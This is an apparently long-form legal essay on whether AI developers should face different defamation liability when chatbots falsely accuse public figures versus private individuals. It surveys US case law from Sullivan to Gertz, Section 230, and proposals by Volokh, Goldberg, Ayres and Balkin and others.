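# Should AI Developers' Liability Differ for Harms to Public Figures and to Private Individuals?

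## How defamation law separates public figures from private individuals

Defamation is the legal wrong of damaging a person's reputation with a false statement. The defendants used to be mostly neighbours, pamphleteers and newspapers, but they now include AI companies whose chatbots produce false claims that real people committed crimes. American courts make it far harder for famous and powerful people to win a defamation case than for everyone else. Judges and lawyers now have to decide whether AI companies should benefit from that difference, as newspapers do.

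In two invented cases, a chatbot falsely reports that someone with no criminal record was convicted of fraud. In the first, a student asks about a United States senator, and the answer includes a fraud conviction in 2011. In the second, the owner of a small building firm asks about a bookkeeper he is thinking of hiring, and the answer says she was convicted of fraud. The same developer, meaning the company that built the AI system and offers it to the public, is responsible for both outputs (the text or images that the system produces in answer to a user). Nobody who works there knew of either output until the lawsuits arrived.

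A private individual, such as a bookkeeper, has to persuade a jury that the developer was negligent. This means showing that a reasonable company would have taken more care, perhaps by testing the chatbot on questions about ordinary people or by building in a check that this developer left out. A senator has to prove more than negligence: he must show actual malice, which means that the developer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to ill will. Actual malice is close to impossible to prove if nobody at the company has ever thought about the senator.

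### What both of them have to prove

Much of a defamation case is the same for public figures and private individuals, including the need to show a false statement of fact. A false claim that someone was "convicted of fraud" qualifies, but "the worst senator in a generation" is an opinion, which can't be checked against a court record. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes does not by itself change this. Eugene Volokh makes this argument in *Large Libel Models?*, an article on liability for AI output, and a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors review legal scholarship, finds it persuasive. Newspaper readers also know that papers sometimes print false stories, but the law still lets them take a given story as factual. The test is whether a reasonable reader would believe the statement.

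Each plaintiff must also show publication, which in defamation law means only that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject. If the bookkeeper types in her own name and reads the answer alone, she has no case yet, but she meets this requirement once the builder asks about her and reads the answer.

The next elements are fault, where the law treats the senator and the bookkeeper differently, and harm. The bookkeeper may find harm more difficult to prove than she expects. The Jotwell reviewer imagines a private plaintiff who can prove that an employer turned her down because of a false output, and thinks her claim is strong. He then imagines a second plaintiff who learns from a friend that a certain question produces a libel about her, but doesn't know which of her neighbours or colleagues have seen it. She may have trouble getting meaningful compensation, even if she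 can prove fault.

### How the two standards came about

Until 1964, the bookkeeper and the senator would have faced the same rules, which plaintiffs could easily meet. Justice Byron White described the older law in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc.* (1985). A plaintiff had to prove a false written statement that exposed him to hatred, contempt or ridicule, and little else. He did not have to show fault, a standard called strict liability. The jury could also award presumed damages, which compensated him for injury to his reputation without requiring him to document it.

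The change began with a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* in March 1960. In it, supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. accused the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, of a "wave of terror" against student protesters. Some of the details were wrong. The students had sung the national anthem, not "My Country, 'Tis of Thee"; police had arrested King four times, not seven; and nobody had padlocked the campus dining hall. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued for libel, though the advertisement mentioned neither his name nor his office. About 35 copies of that day's paper had gone to Montgomery County, and Sullivan offered no evidence of financial loss. The jury awarded him the full $500,000 he had asked for.

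In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned an Alabama libel verdict and held that the First Amendment bars a public official from recovering damages for a falsehood about his official conduct unless he proves actual malice with "convincing clarity". Civil plaintiffs ordinarily need only show that their account is more likely true than not. Alabama allowed truth as a defence, but the Court found this insufficient because critics may withhold statements they believe, even true ones, if they doubt they can prove them in court or cannot afford to try. Lawyers call this withholding of lawful speech a chilling effect.

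In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's own files held stories that would have exposed the errors, but nobody had checked them. The Court ruled that having those stories on file did not amount to knowledge. The guilty state of mind has to belong to the people responsible for the publication, and their failure to check was negligence at most. A developer's training data, the text from which its system learned, may likewise contain the truth about the senator. Under the Court's reasoning, that does not show that anyone at the company knew it. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* adds that an algorithm cannot form intent. It suggests that courts may instead ask whether the company was reckless in how it designed, trained or deployed the model, or in leaving an error uncorrected after someone had complained.

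Three years later, in *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to public figures who hold no office. The Court decided two lawsuits together. Wally Butts, athletic director at the University of Georgia, had sued the *Saturday Evening Post* for reporting that he gave his team's plays to a rival coach before a game. Edwin Walker, a former general, had sued the Associated Press over a dispatch that said he led a violent crowd resisting the enrolment of a black student at the University of Mississippi. Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for four justices, proposed that such plaintiffs should have to show an "extreme departure" from the standards of responsible publishers, which is easier to prove than actual malice. A majority instead sided with Chief Justice Earl Warren, who saw no reason to treat public figures differently from officials and wanted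 to require actual malice for both.

Walker lost. Butts won because the magazine had relied on a man on probation over bad cheques and had never looked at his notes. He kept $460,000, the amount to which the trial judge had cut the jury's award. In a footnote, Harlan added that Butts and his daughter had both warned the magazine before publication that the story was false, and that the warning might by itself have supplied the "mental element" of actual malice. Telling a defendant that a specific statement about a specific person is false gives them notice, which is the senator's most promising route. Volokh argues in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that a developer that receives convincing notice and does nothing to block the falsehood is acting with knowledge or recklessness, whoever the victim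 is.

In 1971 it looked as though the actual malice rule would extend even to private individuals, because a plurality of the Court wanted to apply it whenever the subject was of general interest. The case that stopped this involved Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had shot dead. *American Opinion*, a magazine of the far-right John Birch Society, called Gertz a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter", implied that he had a criminal record, and accused him of masterminding a plot to frame the officer. The managing editor had checked none of this, but he knew nothing about Gertz beyond what he had read in the article, so Gertz lost in the lower courts under the actual malice rule.

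In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may let private individuals recover for defamation on a lesser showing than actual malice, in practice usually negligence, but may not hold publishers or broadcasters strictly liable. In exchange, the Court limited damages. Private plaintiffs who prove only negligence can recover for actual injury, which includes lost income, humiliation and mental anguish. To collect presumed or punitive damages, they must prove actual malice. The Court ordered a new trial for Gertz because his jury had been allowed to award damages without finding fault.

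The last part of the doctrine covers private plaintiffs and private subjects. In 1976 Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reporting agency, falsely told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont construction company, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old whom the agency paid to read court filings had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the company's. The agency sent out a correction but refused to tell Greenmoss who had received the report. The jury awarded $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court let both awards stand without proof of actual malice because the report did not involve a matter of public concern, meaning a subject of legitimate interest to the public. Only three justices joined the main opinion, and two more agreed with the result. The opinion dealt with damages and left open how much fault a private plaintiff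 must prove when the subject is private. Volokh thinks strict liability may still be possible in such cases, but notes that almost all states require negligence anyway.

Put together, the four decisions give this scheme:

| Plaintiff and subject | Fault | Strength of proof | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public official, on official conduct or fitness for office | Actual malice | Clear and convincing | Actual, presumed and punitive |
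| Public figure, on the subjects for which he or she is public | Actual malice | Clear and convincing | Actual, presumed and punitive |
| Private individual, on a matter of public concern | Negligence in most states; never strict liability for the press | More likely than not | Actual injury; presumed and punitive only with actual malice |
| Private individual, on a purely private matter | Negligence in almost all states | More likely than not | Actual, presumed and punitive, even without actual malice |
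| Limited-purpose public figure, on an unrelated subject | As for a private individual | As for a private individual | As for a private individual |

A senator who does manage to prove actual malice can collect every kind of damages. His difficulty is getting that far.

The bookkeeper's place in the table is less certain than the senator's. Judges decide whether a statement is a matter of public concern by looking at its content, form and context. Newspapers report fraud convictions, which suggests public concern. But a private answer to one builder about one job applicant looks much like a confidential credit report to five subscribers, and a court that agreed could let a jury presume her losses. That would help a plaintiff who cannot find out who else asked the same question.

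### The reasons for the difference

The Court gave three reasons for treating the two kinds of plaintiff differently, and they do different work.

One reason the law treats public figures and private individuals differently is that public figures are better able to reply. In *Gertz*, Justice Lewis Powell called self-help the first remedy of any victim of defamation, meaning that the victim can contradict the lie or correct the error to limit the damage. A senator can do this by calling a press conference, while a bookkeeper may only be able to tell her friends. Since she is easier to hurt and less able to repair the harm herself, the state has a stronger interest in giving her a remedy in court. Powell conceded in a footnote that a reply seldom undoes the harm and that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie".

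Powell put more weight on exposure. People who seek office accept closer scrutiny, and most public figures have likewise pushed themselves forward or taken on unusually influential roles. A private individual has made no such choice, so Powell thought she deserved recovery more, in addition to suffering more. Events can drag people into the news against their will, but Powell thought that truly involuntary public figures must be very rare, and that the press could still assume public figures had chosen their exposure.

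The remaining reason is that public debate needs room for error. The *Sullivan* Court reasoned that debate on public issues should be "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open", that mistakes are inevitable in such debate, and that critics who must guarantee every fact will say less. It drew on the Sedition Act of 1798, which made false and malicious writings against the government a crime and which later generations came to regard as unconstitutional. It also noted that officials enjoy immunity for much of what they say about citizens, and thought that citizens criticising officials should have comparable protection. Warren extended the argument to public figures in 1967. He wrote that they influence public life as officials do but voters cannot remove them, so public opinion may be the only check on them.

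The need to leave room for error does not by itself justify treating public figures and private individuals differently. A newspaper reporting on a corruption trial can make an innocent mistake about an unknown witness as easily as about the mayor. If freedom to make mistakes were all that mattered, the 1971 plurality would have been right to look only at the subject matter. The distinction depends on the other two reasons. Powell acknowledged that the press needs breathing space in both kinds of case, but he thought private individuals' stronger claim to compensation tipped the balance in their favor.

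He also acknowledged that the distinction between public figures and private individuals is a generalisation. If courts weighed reputation against free speech in every lawsuit, publishers would not know what they could safely publish and appeal courts would be overwhelmed, so the Court chose a broad rule that would give the wrong result in some cases. For example, a senator whose denial nobody hears must still meet the same standard as other senators.

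Justice White joined the *Sullivan* opinion, but by 1985 he thought it was a mistake. He observed that when an official loses for lack of proof of actual malice, the court usually makes no finding that the statement was false, so the falsehood goes uncorrected and the public may conclude that it was true. His complaint was about newspapers, but it applies at least as well to a chatbot that keeps giving the same answer.

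### Who counts as public

The Court pointed out in 1979 that not all public employees are public officials. The term covers those who have, or appear to have, substantial responsibility for public affairs. For them, the actual malice rule applies to any statement that might bear on their fitness for office, as a false claim of a fraud conviction would for almost any senator.

*Gertz* described two sorts of public figure. A few people have such general fame or influence that they are public figures for all purposes. More often, a person joins a particular controversy and becomes a public figure for that subject alone. Lawyers call such a person a limited-purpose public figure. Suppose the bookkeeper leads a campaign against a new stadium in her town. A false claim that she took money from a rival developer to do it would probably require proof of actual malice, but one about her divorce probably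 would not. Her status depends on what she did in the controversy, and ordinary standing in the community is not enough. Gertz had published books and articles and had served as an officer of civic and professional groups, but none of the prospective jurors at his trial had heard of him, and the Court held that he was a private individual.

Defendants cannot make someone a public figure through their own defamatory statements and then use that status as a defence. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979, text on FindLaw), the plaintiff was Ronald Hutchinson, a scientist who studied aggression by measuring how animals clench their jaws under stress. Senator William Proxmire gave the agencies that had funded Hutchinson a "Golden Fleece" award for wasting public money and sent the news to 275 members of the press. Hutchinson sued, and lower courts held that he was a public figure, partly because he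 had been able to respond in the media. The Supreme Court disagreed because any controversy about his work was a consequence of the award. Being quoted in response to the award did not make him a public figure either, because he lacked the "regular and continuing access to the media" that public figures have.

This means that if reporters write about the chatbot's false answer and the bookkeeper becomes briefly famous as its victim, the developer cannot use the coverage to make her prove actual malice.

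### How a chatbot gets a person wrong

Chatbots produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns in their training data, so they may not reliably distinguish plausible sentences about a person from true ones. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, Volokh sorts the complaints that have reached American courts into types that differ in how much truth underlies the chatbots' statements.

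Some outputs are invented outright, which is hallucination in the full sense. Volokh first took up the subject after a chatbot reported a federal prosecution, of which there was no record, against a man he calls R.R. and attributed quotations to publications in which they did not appear. In other cases the system merges two people, attaching a criminal's record to an innocent man with a similar name, much as the teenager at Dun & Bradstreet did with a bankruptcy. Sometimes the system finds the right person and the right document but overstates what the document says. Sergii Grybniak, one of the newer plaintiffs, settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission after a court found that he had sold securities without registering them. He complains that AI outputs said a court had found him liable for fraud, which no court had done.

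The errors also differ in how easy they are to catch. A search of news archives and court records should reveal that a prosecution was invented, while telling apart two men with the same name takes a second identifying detail, such as a date of birth. Catching the overstated source takes something closer to a lawyer's reading of a settlement, and newspapers often face libel claims over that kind of error.

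### Whether Section 230 would stop the case first

A developer might hope to have both lawsuits dismissed under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act before a court considers whether either plaintiff is a public figure. This 1996 federal statute forbids treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". In the usual example, given by the American libertarian magazine Reason, a user who defames somebody on Facebook is responsible, and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not.

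Section 230 immunity depends on the words coming from someone else, and with a chatbot it is hard to say who that would be. The student who asked about the senator did not supply the conviction. Volokh argues that the program generates the defamatory content even when its developer trained it on other people's writing, so Section 230 will usually not help the developer, and the Jotwell reviewer agrees. GZERO Media's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned the same way at a Supreme Court hearing, where he described AI output as content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", though a judge's remarks at a hearing are not a ruling.

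Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, warned in Fortune (2025) that courts have stretched Section 230 as far as they can to protect platforms and will continue to do so. If he is right, a developer could argue that its software is a neutral tool that works the same way whatever the user asks. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to rule out this argument by denying AI companies immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection.

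Two March 2026 rulings involving Meta suggest that Section 230 immunity may depend on whether a company's software helped write an advertisement or only distributed it. Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) compares them. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped write the text of Facebook advertisements, and the court refused the company immunity. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs focused on how Meta's algorithms spread advertisements, and the court granted immunity. The court later dismissed *Bouck*, holding that federal securities law displaced the plaintiffs' claims.

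Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think the neutral-tool argument should have covered generative AI too, because the advertiser's input shapes the output. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) also stresses that *Bouck* settles little, because the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and no other court has to follow the decision. Still, the case against immunity is stronger for a chatbot that invents a crime than it was for Meta, where an advertiser had supplied part of the message. Other courts also seem increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI, at least when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case at the start, according to a summary by the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

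## The case for keeping the two standards for AI developers

Eugene Volokh, the law professor whose work is the starting point for most later writing on AI and libel, thinks courts can handle claims by both public figures and private individuals under existing law. In his view, a developer is in roughly the same position as a newspaper publisher, but judges must decide what actual malice and negligence mean when no human wrote the sentence. He makes this case at length in *Large Libel Models* (2023) and acknowledges its drawbacks, including that judges and juries without technical training may have to decide which software designs were feasible, as they already do with cars and medicines.

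### Why developers would share a newspaper's protection

The actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment, so developers can rely on it only if the First Amendment covers what chatbots produce. Volokh concedes that a program has no self to express, but he thinks the company is still communicating through it. He compares a developer who writes algorithms to produce reliable answers to a publisher who hires reporters to produce reliable news, and he sees no reason for the law to treat the two differently.

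His other argument does not depend on there being a speaker. On The Volokh Conspiracy, where he serialised the article, he notes that the Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the people who want to read them. In 1965 the Court struck down a restriction on communist propaganda arriving by post. Justice William Brennan thought it unclear whether the First Amendment protected a foreign government's pamphlets, but he voted against the restriction because Americans had a right to receive them. By the same reasoning, the student who asked about the senator would have a right to receive the answer.

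The argument is strongest when the question is about a politician. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh predicts that companies facing negligence suits would limit what their systems say about real people, including true statements. If those people are senators, voters would lose the kind of information that the *Sullivan* Court wanted to keep in circulation. The invented fraud conviction is worth nothing to the student, but on this theory the law tolerates it so that developers don't hold back true answers about senators who really were convicted.

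Jack Balkin, another law professor, has argued that courts should treat AI output more like commercial advertising, which gets less protection when it is false or misleading. Volokh answers that advertising gets less protection for reasons peculiar to it. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1976 that advertisers know their own products and can check what they say about them, and that the hope of profit will keep them advertising even under strict rules. This answers only part of Balkin's point, because a developer has no special knowledge of the senator but does hope for profit, and it might well go on answering questions about politicians under a stricter rule.

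The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether AI output gets this protection. Some justices voiced doubts in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) about protecting decisions that a company hands over to AI. Volokh (2024) acknowledges those doubts in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* but still thinks protection is likely.

### What the company's people have to know

In *Sullivan* the Court asked whether the people responsible for the advertisement knew it was false or were reckless about its truth. Nobody at an AI developer reads a chatbot's answer about a senator before the user does. The employees do know that their system sometimes invents things, but Volokh doesn't think this is enough, because at the design stage they are very unlikely to know that it will say something false about any particular person. Similarly, every newspaper editor knows that some of next year's stories will be wrong, and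 if that general knowledge counted as recklessness, the *Sullivan* rule would protect no newspaper.

Suppose R.R., the man whose federal prosecution the product invented, writes to the company to point out the errors. Somebody there can confirm them by searching a news database. From then on, someone at the company knows that the product is spreading a falsehood about him, or at least that it probably is. Volokh therefore thinks a senator in R.R.'s place would meet the actual malice standard if the company let the claim keep appearing.

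He relies on *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), a Supreme Court case in which a candidate for a judgeship had made tapes available that would have undermined a newspaper's story about him, and nobody at the paper listened to them. The Court repeated that failing to investigate is not enough by itself to prove actual malice. Refusing to hear evidence that has been offered is different, because it suggests deliberate avoidance of the truth.

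Volokh's notice-and-blocking rule would make a developer liable if it receives notice of a specific falsehood and doesn't take reasonable steps to keep its system from repeating it. He accepts that a filter will miss some rewordings and block some harmless answers, but he would make the company prove that filtering is impractical, instead of letting judges assume so. He doubts that a company could show that a system scoring near the 90th percentile on the bar exam can't detect a person's name next to an embezzlement conviction.

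If a chatbot accurately repeats a credible source's accusation and the senator says the source is wrong, Volokh is inclined to think the company needn't investigate who is right. This makes the rule much more useful against invented prosecutions and mixed-up names than against overstated sources, where the company may have a defensible reason to do nothing.

### What a private individual can prove without notice

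The bookkeeper can also send a complaint, but she doesn't have to, because a company can be negligent before it has heard of her. Volokh borrows here from product liability, the law on injuries from defective products, under which a plaintiff can win by showing that the maker left out a reasonable, safer design.

Eugene Volokh's main example of possible negligence is the invented quotation. A developer could check whether each quotation its system attributes to a source exists in the training data, and a jury might find it negligent for not doing so. He makes a similar point about web links. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he reports that in many of his tests, most of the quotations chatbots gave him were incorrect. He suggests that if checking quotations proved infeasible, the program could omit the quotation marks,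 since readers take them to mean that somebody really said the words.

Volokh bases another suggestion on a test in which he asked ChatGPT for ten American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. The answer included a real professor, with the claim that he had faced allegations of plagiarism in 2004 but no conviction. When Volokh asked for more about the allegations, the reply was that there were none. A user who stopped at the first answer would have believed them. Volokh argues that if the system could catch the mistake when asked a follow-up question, it might have been reasonable to make it recheck accusations of misconduct automatically before showing them to anyone.

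He also looked for signs that developers had considered the danger. OpenAI's 100-page technical report on GPT-4, published in 2023, discusses hate speech, self-harm and help with planning attacks, but does not mention libel, defamation or reputation. In ordinary product cases, a manufacturer's failure to consider a particular kind of injury can be evidence against it. The bookkeeper's lawyer could show a jury such a report. It would do little to help the senator, because a company that never considered libel may have been careless, but it had no doubts about the truth of any statement about him.

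Volokh is less sure of this half of his scheme than of the notice rule. A journalist writing about a private individual can reduce the risk of a negligence verdict by checking the story more carefully, but a company answering questions about everybody may not be able to do the same. He therefore wonders whether courts should limit negligent-design claims for harm to reputation, particularly those that go beyond unchecked quotations and links, and describes the question as "a hard call". Against such limits, he cites Justice White's remark that other businesses have to pay for the damage they cause. He thinks this is a fair argument about AI companies, whether or not it is fair to the press.

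A stricter proposal, in the James Madison Institute's *The Journal* (2025), would hold AI providers liable only if, among other conditions, they fail to act after notice. Such a rule would eliminate the bookkeeper's design claim and much of the difference between her position and the senator's, since both would have to complain first and wait to see what the company did.

### Too much liability or too little

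John Goldberg, the torts scholar who reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, accepts most of its legal analysis but expects private individuals to win less often than Volokh does. He first points out that a private plaintiff such as a bookkeeper would have trouble finding out who asked about her, and without knowing that, she can't connect a false answer to a particular loss. Goldberg adds that modern courts control jury awards more tightly, and that a warning to verify answers may make a judge doubt that anyone relied on them.

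Presumed damages would once have spared a private individual much of the difficulty of proving reputational harm. Goldberg points out that a preliminary draft of the new Restatement of defamation law, from March 2023, proposed giving plaintiffs only nominal damages if they offer no specific evidence of such harm. The lower fault standard helps a private individual much less if she proves negligence and then receives only a token sum.

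Volokh worries that crushing liability might lead insurers to refuse to cover AI companies and drive small competitors out of business, while the richest companies cover their own liability. Goldberg thinks too little liability is the likelier danger. He recalls that in the 1990s, a mere hint that internet companies might be liable for their users' words was enough to get Congress to pass Section 230, and he thinks a few court losses could lead to a similar law protecting AI companies. He also thinks judges and legislators are much more comfortable granting immunity than they were for most of the twentieth century.

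Volokh rejects one form of immunity. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* addresses what he considers perhaps the best argument for it, that a chatbot's answer is only a useful first step in the user's own research. Many states protect people who report suspected child abuse in good faith, partly because the officials who receive the reports know they must verify them. According to Goldberg, Volokh thinks chatbot users will often be less careful, and he seems right about the builder, who may just move on to the next applicant.

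Recent advice from practising lawyers supports Goldberg's point about the difficulty. The law firm Benesch tells people who find false AI statements about themselves to gather proof of real-world harm, reliance by others, repeated errors and notice to the platform. Most private individuals will struggle to collect this evidence, and the proof of harm and reliance has nothing to do with whether the plaintiff is famous.

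### Finding fault inside a company

Volokh's scheme requires somebody at the company to be at fault, and the two sides in *Walters v. OpenAI* disagreed sharply about what that means. Mark Walters, a talk show host, sued after ChatGPT described a fictitious legal complaint accusing him of fraud and embezzlement. His lawyers said OpenAI was negligent because it knew that its system hallucinates. OpenAI said that a public figure suing a company must identify specific individuals there who acted with actual malice, and it suggested in a footnote that no one could have that state of mind about a "computer output".

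In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) urged the court to reject both the position that knowing about the risk of hallucination is enough to make a developer negligent and the position that nobody can be at fault because nobody reads outputs as they appear. The clinic, part of New York University's law school, filed the amicus brief from outside the dispute and supported neither party. It argued that the first position would make releasing any chatbot negligent, since many computer scientists believe that developers can reduce hallucination but never eliminate it. Under the second, as Wang and Musser wrote in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, people would have no remedy even when a company knew that its system kept repeating the same false accusation.

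The clinic proposed looking for fault at two points. Before release, it would use a product liability test, as Volokh does, but with stricter conditions. The plaintiff would have to name a different design that was technically feasible and marketable at the time, and the court should ask whether that design would have prevented the outputs about him. Other developers' practices are good evidence here. Leaving out a check would be much harder to excuse once it had become standard practice, even if it had been experimental two years earlier.

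For the period after release, the clinic turned to agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, and in particular to the rules on employers who fail to supervise their staff. The question would be whether the company neglected to control what its system was saying when it could have, for instance by updating its filters or cutting off users who abuse the service. The comparison is limited because an employee, unlike an AI system, can understand an instruction and be disciplined for ignoring it. Musser and colleagues conceded that it was unclear whether OpenAI could have prevented the outputs about Walters.

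They also thought OpenAI had read too much into *Sullivan*. The ruling about the newspaper's files did not require a plaintiff to find the employee who composed the sentence. In their view, people who choose the training data or decide whether to filter a claim can be responsible enough for the output.

The clinic gave two examples of conduct that could amount to actual malice. The first is ignoring credible notice. When Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false claim that he had been convicted of bribery, OpenAI filtered the claim out, and the clinic argued that refusing would have come close to *Harte-Hanks*. The second example requires no complaint. In 2022 a computer scientist trained a language model on posts from 4chan, a website notorious for conspiracy theories about Hillary Clinton and other prominent people. A developer who chose such material, knowing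 that it was full of lies about them, could be reckless before anyone used the model. This example is extreme, because the training data of an ordinary chatbot also contains lies about senators but was not chosen for that reason.

According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the judge eventually ruled for OpenAI, finding no fault under either standard. But in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge let an activist's suit over AI output go forward.

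*Walters* left the wider question open. *Defamation by AI*, a paper from June 2026, proposes a scheme of "redistributed actual malice". An algorithm can't know that a statement is false, so courts would look for fault among its developers, deployers and users. Developers would face heightened liability once they had notice of a specific false output. Deployers, the businesses that use a model in their own services, would face a negligence standard that varies with the setting. The actual malice rule would still protect users who pass on what a chatbot told them, but it would be adjusted because everyone now knows chatbots invent things.

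The proposal's treatment of people who repeat AI answers seems the most useful part. A campaign worker who posts an unchecked AI answer about a senator's fraud conviction has had more warning than someone who trusted a newspaper, so a court might find recklessness more readily. Applying different standards to developers and deployers is harder to square with keeping *Sullivan* intact. The Constitution requires a senator to prove actual malice when he sues over a statement about his fitness for office, whether the defendant built the model or deployed it. And a company that runs its own chatbot is both developer and deployer, so a court would have to decide which standard applied to the same answer.

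### What the new Restatement says

Courts may look for guidance to the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose Restatements summarise judge-made law. The Institute's members approved the first chapter of a new Restatement on defamation on May 20, 2026 (American Law Institute, *Daily Update*, 2026). People may cite the draft as the Institute's position until the official text appears.

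The draft Restatement deliberately does not address the difference between public figures and private individuals. Robert Post, who is drafting it with Lyrissa Lidsky, told The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight* that they set out only the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case, and not the constitutional requirements added since 1964. The draft therefore leaves in place the actual malice rule for public figures from *Sullivan* and *Butts*, which a Restatement couldn't change anyway.

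The draft also covers private plaintiffs such as the bookkeeper. The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander* reprints a comment from it stating that the common law now requires every defamation plaintiff to prove fault, and that speakers are not liable for words whose falsity they "could not reasonably have" foreseen. A court that follows this comment would rule out the strict liability that Volokh thinks is still theoretically possible on purely private matters. It would still have to decide what a developer can foresee, since the company knows that some answers will be false but not which ones. The same comment applies one set of rules to written, spoken and any other kind of communication, so it should make no difference whether the chatbot types or speaks its accusation.

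None of the fourteen sections in the American Law Institute's *Torts* draft is devoted to AI. *The ALI Reporter* (2026) lists a separate project on civil liability for artificial intelligence among the Institute's current work.

Volokh argues that AI companies should be at least as liable as bookshops, which under the 1977 Restatement become liable once they learn that a particular book on their shelves is defamatory. Post says the new draft changes the bookshop rule to allow for new means of communication, which could weaken this part of Volokh's argument. Post also says that nobody publishes a defamation without knowing the content of what they pass on. A developer could rely on this, since none of its employees knew what the chatbot told the builder. The bookkeeper would answer that a bookshop passes on other people's words, whereas the developer's own system composed these. Volokh's notice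 rule doesn't depend on the bookshop comparison, since *Harte-Hanks* concerned a newspaper's own story, but he would lose a convenient argument for a minimum level of liability.

### A senator defamed once

Existing law fits worst when a public figure is harmed before anyone has complained. Suppose the student posts the chatbot's answer about the senator on a local forum in March, and a donor who sees it withdraws her support. The senator's staff find the post in May and write to the developer, which blocks the claim within a week. By Volokh's reasoning, the developer is not liable for a knowing falsehood, because nobody there knew of the claim before May and the company then blocked it promptly, so the senator recovers nothing from the developer. If the same thing had happened to the bookkeeper, she could still sue over March and April by showing that the design was careless.

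People who want to keep the two standards can reply that this is how the rule is supposed to work. The *Sullivan* Court knew that some officials would go uncompensated for falsehoods about them, and accepted this to protect open debate. The senator may also have someone else to sue. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends a result in which a person defamed by a chatbot would have a better chance of winning against a newspaper that printed the falsehood than against the company that made the chatbot.

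Those replies are reasonable but don't fully resolve the difficulty. A newspaper story has an author and usually an editor, and a plaintiff can ask, as Butts could, what they doubted and which sources they ignored. A chatbot's first false answer has no such people behind it, so unless the senator can prove something like the 4chan example, the actual malice standard in effect requires him to complain first. To do that he has to learn of the false answer, but a chatbot's answers, unlike newspaper stories, appear in private conversations, and a great many people could receive the false one before his office hears of it.

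The gap between the two standards is harder to defend for people who are barely public figures. If a bookkeeper leads a campaign against a stadium and a chatbot falsely says she took a bribe to do it, she probably has to prove actual malice, as a senator would, but she has no staff to look for false answers about her.

Testing makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer asks its chatbot about every sitting senator before release, finds invented convictions for several of them, and releases it anyway. Because its employees knew of the falsehoods, those senators would have a good argument for actual malice under the clinic's reasoning. A developer that ran no such tests would not know of the falsehoods and would be less exposed to the senators' claims, even though its chatbot was no more accurate. *Harte-Hanks* would help senators suing that developer only if they could show that it had avoided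 testing so that it would not find out.

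## The case for one standard whoever is harmed

Two groups of critics think the senator and the bookkeeper should face the same rule when they sue a developer. One group would make the senator's case easier by requiring the developer to take reasonable care whoever its chatbot defames. The other would make the bookkeeper's case harder by requiring her to complain first and usually letting her sue only if the developer ignored her. The second proposal would be easier to adopt, because the First Amendment limits how much liability a state can impose on a publisher but doesn't require it to impose any. A state court or legislature could therefore restrict the bookkeeper's claim on its own, while making the senator's case easier would require a change in constitutional law.

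### Software with nothing in mind

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew, while AI systems don't have intentions as people do. A company could therefore avoid liability by giving an employee's job to software. They think nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a person with software.

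Courts already judge people whose thoughts they can't read and corporations that have no thoughts. Sometimes they assign an intention, as when they presume that someone who knew an injury was practically certain meant to cause it. In other cases they ignore intentions and ask what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Where a plaintiff suing a human would have to prove knowledge or recklessness, a plaintiff suing over an AI system would have to prove only that the people who designed, maintained or deployed it had not taken reasonable care. Negligence would remain the test where it already applies, so the senator would have to prove only what the bookkeeper already does.

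Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why the law considers a speaker's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant had some understanding of how threatening his messages were. Justice Elena Kagan explained that people who are unsure what the law allows would otherwise censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin think the actual malice rule has the same purpose, and that it doesn't apply to a chatbot because a chatbot doesn't censor itself for fear of a lawsuit.

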